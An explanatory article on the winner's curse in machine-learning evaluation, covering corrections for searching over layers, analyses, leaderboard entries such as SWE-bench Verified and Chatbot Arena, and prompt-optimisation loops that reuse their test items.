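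Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers whose scores are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9 between any two. The Bonferroni correction requires an effect of 2.96 standard errors, which makes the chance of any false positive about 0.8%, far below the permitted 5%. The maximum-statistic test lowers the threshold to about 2.24. If one layer has an effect that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time, Bonferroni detects it 32% of the time and the maximum-statistic test 60%.

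Bonferroni also needs many more shuffles than the maximum-statistic test. Robbani noticed that head 16 in layer 11 kept appearing among the top ten, and tested it separately on all six types. The study reports that its p-values remain significant after multiplication by 1,024. But this test used 1,000 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives more than 1. Passing Bonferroni at 0.05 would take at least 20,479 shuffles, while the maximum-statistic test covers the same 1,024 heads with 2,000.

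The gain in power depends on the data. In another experiment, Robbani tested whether the model uses its information about groups when it answers questions. Robbani copied the activations of all 32 heads in a layer from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, and measured whether the answers moved towards the first group's real opinions. For race and ideology, layer 11 had the largest effect of the 32 layers. Its p-value was 0.0020 before correction and 0.066 after the maximum-statistic correction. Bonferroni would have given about 0.063, so the layers must have behaved almost like independent tests.

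Robbani relies on the uncorrected p-value of 0.0020 because the earlier correlation study had already singled out layer 11. This is fair because the choice came from a different measurement. It also means that whether the result is significant depends on why the researcher looked at layer 11.

### Which data may be shuffled

A permutation test is valid only if every shuffled version of the data is as likely as the real one under the null hypothesis. This condition, called exchangeability, often fails because some observations are related.

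The copying experiment used 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions for each pair, giving 240 results per type. If copying had no effect, each result would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips signs at random instead of shuffling labels. It applies the same flips at every layer to preserve the correlation between layers. When Robbani flipped the 240 signs separately, the best layer was significant for four of the six types, with p = 0.0005 for race and ideology. But the 20 results for one pair share the same two groups, so their random errors tend to go in the same direction. Flipping all 20 signs together gave the p-value of 0.066, and no type was significant.

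Attention heads in the same layer also belong in one group, because they receive the same input. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares heads that retrieve facts from long texts with other heads, and shuffles the "retrieval" and "other" labels only within each layer.

A head that responded only to shared words could also pass Robbani's main test. Groups that share an attribute, such as being Democrats, have similar prompts as well as similar opinions, and shuffling the group names destroys both similarities. Robbani checked this with a small model that measures how similar the wording is. Wording alone had a correlation of 0.21 to 0.64 with the survey distances. With wording held constant, head 16 in layer 11 still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.59 for five types, but only 0.23 for race and religion (p = 0.056).

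### Rival analyses and the minP adjustment

The same test works when the configurations are different ways to analyse one dataset. In *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024) studied whether blood oxygen levels during brain surgery affect complications afterwards. Analysing their data on 3,163 operations required five choices, such as whether to drop or fill in missing values and whether to summarise the oxygen readings by mean or median. Together, these choices give 48 reasonable analyses.

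Some of the 48 analyses use logistic regression and others use Fisher's exact test, so their test statistics are not comparable. The minP adjustment converts each result to a p-value and uses the smallest in place of the largest score. The researcher shuffles the outcomes, reruns all 48 analyses, records the smallest p-value and repeats. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at or below the smallest from the unshuffled data.

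To measure false positives, Mandl and colleagues kept real oxygen values and assigned complications at random. At least one of the 48 analyses was significant in about 70% of the simulated datasets with 100 patients and 76% of those with 3,000. Forty-eight independent tests would have given 91%, so the analyses behaved like roughly 24 to 28 independent ones. With the minP adjustment, the rate stayed at 5% for every sample size. Bonferroni kept it below 5% but reduced power. Holm's procedure would not have helped, since it treats the smallest p-value as Bonferroni does.

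Mandl and colleagues also describe an earlier dispute in which the correction made a large difference. A study had reported that women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to have boys, with p = 0.0034. Its critics repeatedly shuffled the babies' sexes and reran the tests for all the foods in the survey. About 28% of the shuffles produced at least one p-value that small.

The minP guarantee is generally weaker than Bonferroni's because it covers only the case in which none of the analyses has a real effect. Mandl and colleagues consider that sufficient, since all 48 analyses address the same question and a false positive from one does little harm if another is right. That argument doesn't apply to a claim that a signal is in layer 11 and absent from layer 20.

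Shuffling also becomes difficult when the analysis adjusts for other variables, such as a patient's age. Shuffling the oxygen values breaks their connection with age as well as with complications, and shuffling the complications breaks their connection with age too. A researcher can instead choose the analysis on one part of the data and test it on the rest. This loses power too, but it works even if the researcher no longer knows how many analyses they tried.

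### Why new random seeds don't correct for selection

Instead of applying these corrections, researchers often rerun the winning configuration with new random seeds and compute a confidence interval. Guérand and Nguyen (2026) did this in *Topological Steering* for a new way to steer a model's refusals of harmful requests. The usual steering vector is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They use only certain clusters of harmful prompts, which they find by analysing the shape of the data. They measure how well each vector separates harmful from harmless prompts and report the gain over the usual one.

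They computed the vectors on training prompts and measured the gain on held-out prompts. But for each of six models, they tried 13 layers and reported the largest gain on the held-out prompts, so the same prompts were used to choose the layer and to measure its gain.

Choosing the layer with the largest gain would probably produce a positive result even if the new vector were no better than the old one, so the six positive gains are weak evidence for Guérand and Nguyen's conclusion that the method works across models. If each layer's gain were as likely to be positive as negative, the best of 13 independent layers would have a positive gain 99.99% of the time. Correlation between layers lowers that figure, but a positive gain would still be likely. Five of the gains were between 0.001 and 0.018, on scores of almost 2. The sixth, for Gemma 2 9B, was 0.75, but picking the largest gain favours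 layers where the old vector does badly, and the old vector scored only 0.50 at Gemma's chosen layer.

Guérand and Nguyen tuned the method further on Llama 3.1 8B, again ranking settings by the gain on held-out prompts. They ran the chosen configuration with five new seeds and got an average gain of 0.0092, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0065 to 0.0119. They conclude that the gain is not due to noise.

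The measured gain is the true gain plus chance error from the choice of held-out prompts and chance error from the run. New seeds change only the error from the run. All five runs used the same prompts, so a configuration that won because it suited those prompts would keep its advantage in every run. More seeds would narrow the interval around the inflated value.

The best of the 16 useless prompts, which solved 270 of its 500 tasks, would show the same effect. If success depends mostly on which tasks the agent gets, rerunning that prompt on the same 500 tasks will give about 270 successes again, however many seeds the researcher tries. On 500 new tasks, it would solve about 250.

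The five seeds were also subject to some selection, because Guérand and Nguyen had used these runs to discard weaker candidates. They then chose the final settings from the shortlist by how much steering increased harmful answers, according to two automatic judges. One judge flagged 53 of 104 answers before steering and 72 after, and the other flagged one before and three after. These counts are the study's main behavioural result, and they come from the same judging used to choose the settings.

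Choosing the layer on training data avoids the problem. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) also used Llama 3.1 8B and searched all 32 layers, both for detecting behaviours such as deception and for steering them. They chose the layers for both tasks on training data and scored the results on separate datasets. Their deception detectors were nearly perfect on data like the training set, but the best scored only 0.72 on the new datasets, where 0.5 is guessing. The drop is probably mostly due to the different kind of data, not the winner's curse.

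Their comparison still has a bias, which they disclose. They chose the layers using one type of detector and then compared several types at those layers, which favours the type they used to choose.

### Randomised networks as the null

Shuffling the labels gives a baseline for a network whose activations are unrelated to the labels. An untrained network beats this baseline because its activations still depend on the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for multiple tests, found "active" brain regions. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. Across many layers and components, several correlations between its activations and the sentiment of 300 film reviews were significant at 0.05. According to the paper,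 a standard correction would probably remove these.

Correcting for the search over layers does not remove a signal that networks with random weights also contain. To test for such a signal, researchers trained classifiers on each layer of a trained BERT and of 100 copies with random weights, using 1,000 reviews. The p-value is the share of all 101 networks that do at least as well as the trained one, which is itself counted. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies at predicting parts of speech.

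*PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studies small networks that solve physics equations. It breaks each network's activations into 512 components and searches for the one that best matches a physical quantity, such as the steepness of a shock wave. The null distribution comes from 20 other networks, five untrained and 15 trained on different equations. Each goes through the same procedure, including the search, so the null is a distribution of best scores, as in the maximum-statistic test.

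The best component beat the 95th percentile of this baseline for 13 of 25 quantities, and a classifier that used the whole layer beat it for 16. The researchers did not correct for the number of quantities, so one or two of the 25 would be expected to pass by chance. For the heat equation, the best component had a correlation of 0.80 with its target, but none of the equation's three quantities passed, because other networks did just as well.

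Patil and colleagues also tried shuffling, and all 25 quantities passed easily. The quantities and the activations of any network both vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling the points destroys this smoothness, so the shuffled data are not a fair comparison.

A network can outperform other networks without having learned its equation. One network in the study failed to solve its equation, with an error of 98%, but its best components still passed for all four quantities.

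The researchers then recorded five predictions, with thresholds, before training networks on three new equations. All five held, and 23 of the 24 checks passed. In one of the new equations, the whole layer predicted the diffusion term almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), while the 95th percentile for the other networks was 0.15. The researchers had already settled the choices that might have inflated the earlier results, so this confirmation needs no correction for the original search.

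## Leaderboards: the top score on SWE-bench and unpublished entries on Chatbot Arena

In the cases so far, a single research team usually ran the search. On a public leaderboard, many teams submit systems, and the top score is the best of all the submissions. That score is therefore subject to the winner's curse, even though nobody set out to pick a lucky one.

Whether an outsider can correct for the selection of a top score depends on what the leaderboard site publishes. The site for SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, shows which tasks each listed system solved. Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, has allowed companies to test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one.

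### Resampling the tasks of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects, and a system's score is the share it solves. In February 2026 the leaderboard had 173 entries, most of which combined a language model with an agent, a program that lets the model read and edit code. Two entries tied for first place with 396 problems solved (79.2%), and the third-place entry solved 394. Both of the top entries used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

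Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much of the top score is luck. They use a bootstrap, which imitates new benchmarks by drawing tasks from the existing one:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, putting each one back so that it can come up again. Every drawn task brings the results of all 173 systems with it.
2. Compute each system's score on the 268 tasks and rank the systems again.
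3. Take the system that is now first, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the 268.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because the overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

With N tasks in the benchmark and m in each resample, the correction is

√(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the resample − the same system's score on all N tasks).

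Resampling treats the 500 tasks as if they were the unlimited supply of problems that a benchmark samples from. Nobody knows how the leading systems would score on the real supply, but the researcher can compare the winner's score in each resample with its score on all 500 tasks to see how much selection inflated the resampled score. Drawing whole tasks also preserves the correlation between systems that tend to fail on the same problems.

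The winner of a resample scored about 1.5 points higher on it than on the full benchmark. After rescaling, this gives a correction of 1.12 points for a sole leader and about 0.7 for second place. Because the two leaders are tied, Xu and colleagues subtract the average of the two corrections, 0.90 points, from each score, which lowers both from 79.2% to 78.3%.

Every other position on the leaderboard gets its own correction, since sorting also affects the scores further down. Among equally good systems, the ones at the bottom have scores that are too low by chance.

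### New records

In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, with a median increase of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that the current leaders' scores are 0.90 points too high, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that. They advise developers to claim a new state of the art only if the lead is larger than the estimated inflation.

Luck alone can produce a series of records. If 173 equally good systems joined a leaderboard one after another, with no ties, the tenth would have a 1 in 10 chance of setting a record, the hundredth a 1 in 100 chance, and so on. The expected number of records, counting the first entry, is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/173, or nearly six.

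The comparison with 0.90 points is only a rule of thumb, because the previous record was also too high and some of the inflation cancels out. A direct test would compare the old and new leaders on the tasks where their results differed. If there were 60 such tasks, the new leader would need to win at least 37 to be significantly better at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test, a lead of 14 tasks, or 2.8 points. Even that threshold is too lenient if a researcher tests the system only because it came first.

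### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails at ties

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, as many as the benchmark has. That method underestimates the inflation when the leading systems are equally good.

Suppose two systems would each solve 79% of such problems in the long run, and their results are independent. On 500 tasks, the better of the two scores will be 1.03 points too high on average. The scores will typically be about two points apart, so say they are 80% and 78%. The ordinary bootstrap resamples as if this gap were real, with scores varying around 80% and 78%, and the system that scored 80% wins 78% of the resamples. Because the same system usually wins, selection has less effect in the resamples, and the estimated inflation is 0.76 points instead of 1.03.

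Drawing fewer tasks makes the resampled scores noisier, so the accidental gap matters less. After rescaling, the estimate is 0.87 points with 268 tasks and 1.02 with 12, and the second is almost exactly right.

Adding tasks to the benchmark does not fix the ordinary bootstrap. The accidental gap between two tied systems shrinks, but the noise in the resamples shrinks at the same rate, so the gap distorts the estimate as much as before. Xu and colleagues prove that the inflation left after their correction shrinks faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, if the resample size m grows with N but m/N goes to zero.

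When systems truly differ, small resamples correct too much, because they hide real gaps as well as accidental ones. Xu and colleagues simulated two systems with true scores of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better one nearly always wins, so its score is too high by less than 0.01 points on average. Their method subtracts 0.18 points with resamples of 268 tasks and 0.82 points with resamples of 41.

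No general rule gives the right number of tasks to draw. Xu and colleagues chose m = N^0.9, or 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500, before looking at any results. An exponent of 0.4, which gives 12 tasks, would have increased the correction for first place from 1.12 points to 1.91. Of the exponents they tried, from 0.4 to 0.9, the one they chose gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks they analysed. The corrected score of 78.3% is therefore probably still too high if the top systems are close to tied.

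### Testing the correction on held-out tasks

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random. They ranked the systems and computed the correction on one half, then scored the same systems on the other half. They repeated this 200 times for each benchmark.

Before correction, the winner's score was too high by 2.38 points on average across the 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points, counting overcorrections as errors. Both figures are for half-sized benchmarks, where the inflation is about 1.4 times as large as on the full set. The table covers six of the benchmarks. A negative error means the corrected score was too low.

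| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Corrected top score | Winner's error on split data | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 1.96 | 0.18 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 2.62 | 0.23 |
| WildBench (chat) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 0.22 | −0.41 |
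| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 4.35 | −1.59 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 7.83 | 3.22 |

The error shrank on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. It grew slightly on Tau2 Telecom and on a pooled version of LiveBench, where one system is clearly ahead and there was little to correct. The largest errors remain on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

Split data can't show the true scores, so Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average before correction and by 0.21 after. With the ordinary bootstrap, it was still 0.46 points too high, so that method is a reasonable fallback in practice despite its flaw.

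The improvement for any one leaderboard is much smaller. In the simulation, the root-mean-square error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes the average effect of picking the best system, but a benchmark of 500 tasks still measures each system imprecisely.

Adding tasks would reduce both problems. If the group of top systems stayed the same, SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to lower the inflation from 1.12 points to 0.5.

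### Thirteen systems in the leading tier

The same resamples show which systems could plausibly have come first. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place system in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also report the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of resamples for each system, which is 1 to 6 for both leaders and 1 to 7 for the third-place system.

They then sort the systems into tiers. Starting from the top, a system joins the current tier if its range shares at least one rank with the range of every system already in it. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 members, whose ranges all include rank 6. The tier grows to 24 members if the ranges cover 95% of the resamples instead of 80%.

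The count of 13 tied systems may be too high. A resample of 268 tasks is about 1.4 times as noisy as the full benchmark, and Xu and colleagues rescale the score correction for this but not the ranges of ranks. The extra noise does no harm if the 13 systems are truly tied, but if they differ a little, it makes them look more alike than they would on all 500 tasks.

### Independent tasks and exact ties

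The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one large pool. The 500 problems come from only 12 projects, though, and an agent that copes well with one project's code will probably solve several of its problems. Xu and colleagues tested the effect by changing the way they resampled. When they kept each project's share of the tasks fixed, the correction for first place was 1.20 points and the leading tier had 12 members. When they let all of a project's tasks move together, the correction was 1.16 points but the tier shrank to four. The size of the inflation is therefore fairly secure, while the number of systems tied for the lead is not. (The last test also used the full benchmark's noise level, which probably accounts for part of the drop.)

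The proofs also assume that systems fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between the groups. Xu and colleagues treat this as an approximation for systems too close to tell apart, and they warn that the method can leave some inflation or overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the noise.

The correction also accounts only for the choice among listed entries. Teams run the benchmark themselves and submit the results, and the 500 problems are public. A team that tried 20 settings of its agent and submitted the best one appears on the leaderboard as a single entry. Xu and colleagues note that their method doesn't address biases such as this selective reporting and training on the test problems.

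### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a skill β. The probability that model i beats model j is

1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

The site estimates the skills that best explain all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time and a 50-point lead to winning 57%. Because the model accounts for the opponent's strength, the site can compare two chatbots that have never been matched against each other.

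These estimates are trustworthy only if the votes behind each published rating are a fair sample of how the model performs. Suppose a company enters ten versions of a model under code names and publishes only the one with the highest rating. The votes for each version are still a fair sample, but choosing the highest rating favors versions whose votes happened to come out well. The published rating is therefore too high on average, and the Bradley–Terry model has no term for the nine unpublished ratings.

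*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how common this was. Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team collected about 5,900 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The table gives the number of private versions the team attributed to each company.

| Company | Main leaderboard | Additional on the vision leaderboard |
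|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |

Cohere's four versions on the main leaderboard were part of the study. Meta's count is high partly because it was about to release Llama 4, and a company with no launch in those three months would have had less to test. The counts are estimates, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong and another 14 private models did not identify their maker. But the difference between 27 and one or two is too large for these errors to explain. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 versions to "one provider" without naming Meta.

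### How much private testing raises a score

Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose versions have an average rating of 1200 and recorded the best rating among them. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in a summary in their paper, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. Both can't be right for the same simulation, because the best of 20 versions is on average at least as good as the best of ten.

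The gain depends on how much the measured ratings vary. For N versions it is

√(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × m_N,

where σ_true is the spread of the versions' true ratings, σ_noise is the error from the limited number of votes, and m_N is the same multiplier as in the formula for the winner's curse. Singh and colleagues calculate that σ_noise is about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would therefore require true ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require about 26.

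If 27 versions are identical, the whole gain from picking the highest-rated one is luck. After 3,000 votes, that luck makes the published rating about 13 points too high on average.

Now suppose that the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of the 27 will have a measured rating about 42 points above the average version. About 38 of those points are real, because the company has found a version that voters prefer, and only about 4 are luck.

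Singh and colleagues describe both kinds of gain as selection bias and stress that the second kind remains however many votes come in. Those 38 points make the published rating a poor basis for comparing companies, as an unequal tuning budget would, but they don't make the rating wrong. In another of their simulations, a company with the weaker family of models overtakes a stronger rival because it can choose among several versions while the rival submits only one.

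They also tested the effect on the site itself by entering the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names in March 2025. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap of 17 is what we would expect from chance. If the margins are 95% intervals, the higher of two such ratings is about 6 points too high on average.

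They then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, that had both been candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it is probably real. Neither experiment produced a gain close to 100 points, but each used only two versions.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena argues that the simulation provides no evidence about its site, because Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the ratings arbitrarily and the spread determines the result. LMArena calculates that testing 50 versions raises a rating by about 11 points after 3,000 votes. It adds that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive, and that any larger gain must come from a better model.

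The operators are right about the arbitrary spread, and their 11 points are close to the 14 that the formula gives for 50 identical versions. But their figure covers only luck and leaves out the advantage of choosing among versions that differ. They regard that advantage as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The site does help a company that uses it this way, but that doesn't help a reader who takes the leaderboard as a comparison of what each company can build with the same opportunities.

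The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Both accounts can be true, because a rule can be open to everyone while only the largest companies know about it or have many versions to test.

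LMArena announced three changes. It would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release, and it would mark the models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would also label the released model's rating "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

New votes are a sound remedy because they arrive after the company has chosen a version, but they remove the inflation completely only if the final rating excludes the old votes. Suppose a company tests 27 identical versions with 2,000 votes each, so that the best rating is about 16 points too high, and the chosen version then receives 2,000 new votes. A rating computed from the new votes alone is not inflated, while one that pools old and new votes is still about 8 points too high. LMArena does not say which it would use.

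The threshold also leaves most private testing unlabeled. Only Meta tested more than ten versions in the counts by Singh and colleagues. A company that tests ten identical versions for 2,000 votes each would gain about 12 points by luck, and its rating would carry no label.

Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish the score of every version permanently, and to limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. LMArena's plans include neither change. The platform has since changed its name to Arena, and its website carries the same reply.

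### What an outsider can correct

Anyone with an ordinary computer can repeat Xu and colleagues' calculation for SWE-bench Verified without running any models again, because the site publishes the results of all 173 entries on every task.

The same calculation on Chatbot Arena's published votes would leave out the private versions. Suppose one company tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the best, while a rival with an equally good model publishes its only one. The first company's rating will be too high by about 2.0 standard errors. A bootstrap that resamples the votes for the two published models would account only for a choice between two candidates, and would subtract at most about 0.56 standard errors. Adding more votes for the published models would not fix this, because the data would still exclude the 26 unpublished versions.

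An outsider who knew that 27 versions were tested could correct the score more accurately, but would still need to know how much the versions differed. After 3,000 votes, the right correction is about 13 points if the versions were identical and about 4 if their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20. The site and the company have the ratings needed to work this out. Singh and colleagues could count the code names but could not see the final scores.

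Publishing every private score would therefore allow a correction like the one for SWE-bench. Arena also has a simpler way to remove the inflation due to luck, because visitors supply new votes every day. It can discard the votes cast before a company chose its version, without knowing how many versions the company tested. SWE-bench Verified has a fixed set of 500 problems, so its maintainers can estimate the inflation in the top score but would need new problems to measure the winner again.

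## Prompt optimisers and self-improvement loops that reuse their test items

A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks can measure a winning configuration fairly only once, but programs that improve their own prompts measure winners on the same few tasks dozens of times in a single run.

A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for a better prompt. A language model writes new versions of the current prompt, the program scores each one on a small set of test items, and the best version replaces the current prompt if it scores higher. Then the cycle repeats. In a self-improvement loop, the same model writes the new versions and follows the prompt.

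*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, BudgetAPO. It draws 10 to 30 items at the start and scores every candidate prompt on them, two candidates per round. The sets are small because every score costs money. With a limit of 250 model calls, it can complete 11 rounds with 10 items but only four with 25. Small sets make the scores noisy, and a score on ten graduate-level questions has a standard error of about 15 points. Liu and colleagues report the final prompt's score on a separate test pool, so their published results don't include luck from the search. A user who reads only the optimiser's log will see the score on the 10 to 30 items used in the search.

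### What one use of held-out data restores

Held-out data are data that played no part in choosing the configuration. Suppose the researcher with 16 useless prompts takes the winner, which solved 270 of its 500 tasks, and runs it on 500 new tasks. The new results don't depend on why that prompt won, so an ordinary p-value calculated from them alone is valid.

The researcher needs no correction for the 16 prompts, or for any earlier experiments that nobody counted.

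Suppose the new p-value is 0.20, and the researcher writes another prompt and tests it on the same 500 tasks. There are now two chances of a false positive. If the researcher learns only that each test failed, and stops at the first success, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests is valid after 20 attempts, because the researcher would have tried the same prompts after any run of failures.

Prompt optimisers receive exact scores, often along with a record of which items went wrong, and after each success they continue from the prompt that succeeded. The next prompt therefore depends on details of the test items, and a different set of items would have led to different prompts. Nobody can list all the tests that might have been run, so there is no obvious number to divide 0.05 by in a Bonferroni correction.

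### The theory of adaptive reuse

Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. The theory starts from the easy case, in which the researcher fixes the whole list of configurations in advance. With 95% probability, the scores of all m configurations on n items lie within

√(ln(2m / 0.05) / (2n))

of their true values. For 100 configurations and 500 items, this is 9.1 points. For a million configurations, it is 13.2 points. A fixed list can grow enormously without much harm.

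An adaptive search can inflate a test score far more than picking the best of many independent attempts. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that needs no knowledge of the subject. On a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, a competitor could submit 100 sets of random answers, keep the sets that scored above 50%, and then submit the majority answer of those sets to each question. Each kept set matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final submission would score about 60%, compared with about 56% for the best of the random sets. With 1,000 random sets, the scores would be about 79% and 57%. On new questions, all of these submissions would score about 50%.

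The remedies limit how much each reported result reveals about the held-out items. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard displays a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a step of one point, the displayed score can change at most 100 times, no matter how many entries are submitted, which gives the random-answer attack very little information. The possible error of the displayed best score then grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries.

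*The reusable holdout* (Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that compares each candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two agree within a tolerance, the researcher sees only the training score. Otherwise, the researcher sees the held-out score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The researcher can test vastly more candidates than there are held-out items, provided few candidates overfit. Once the budget runs out, the researcher needs new held-out data.

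### Why Kaggle competitions showed little overfitting

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues examined the effect of test-set reuse in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public test set throughout a competition, and a second set, used once, decides the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public set. Hardt co-wrote both this study and the two theoretical papers.

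The findings are compatible because the theory describes the worst case of reuse, while the competitions show typical outcomes. Kaggle's entrants were trying to predict well and did not submit votes over random answers. Their models also tend to resemble one another. Horia Mania, John Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that image classifiers agree with each other much more often than their accuracies imply, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting.

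The size of the test set also matters. On a test set of 10,000 items, the best of 1,000 equally good models would score at most about 1.6 points too high, or half that if their scores correlated at 0.75. Consistent with this, choosing the best of 80 candidates on the test data gained only 0.27 points in the AutoML searches of Zhang and Zhao (2026).

A self-improvement loop may have only 16 test items. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is 12.5 points, and the best of 80 equally good prompts with independent errors would score about 30 points above its true accuracy.

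### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much reusing test items for selection inflates scores. They ran loops with open-weight Qwen models and also scored the results on 600 items held out from selection.

In each of 20 generations, a model received its current instruction, a task description and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set, which stayed the same throughout the run. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), sorting customers' messages to a bank by topic (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the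 question."

After some exploratory runs, they wrote down five hypotheses and a design for a larger study before starting it. The larger study used new held-out items and eight random seeds per condition. The examples of mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows, in percentage points, the true gain over the starting instruction and how much the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy.

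| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Excess score, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess score, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

1.5B and 7B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. The excess was significantly smaller with the larger selection set in three of the four settings, and on Banking77 the decrease fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). The true gain was larger with the larger selection set on TREC, but not on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points on average, although the instructions did not improve.

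Going from 16 items to 256 cuts the standard error by a factor of four. After Hu and Tang subtracted the starting instruction's luck on the selection items, the inflation fell by a factor of eight, from 13.6 points to 1.7. Larger sets reduce inflation both by making the scores less noisy and by letting true differences between the candidates decide more of the choices.

### Mostly harmful rewrites

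In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. On average, a later rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

Accepting only apparent gains overstates them more when most candidates are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true score by 6 points and the standard error of the comparison is also 6 points. The rewrite will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the measured change exceeds the true one by 9.2 points on average, so the 6-point loss appears in the log as an average gain of about 3 points.

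Hu and Tang estimated the overstatement from the spread of the candidates' true effects, the noise in their scores and this acceptance effect. For changes accepted in the first generation, when the selection items had not yet been reused, the estimates were 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points for sets of 16, 64 and 256 items, and the observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The match is good only on average, since individual settings differed from the estimates by several points.

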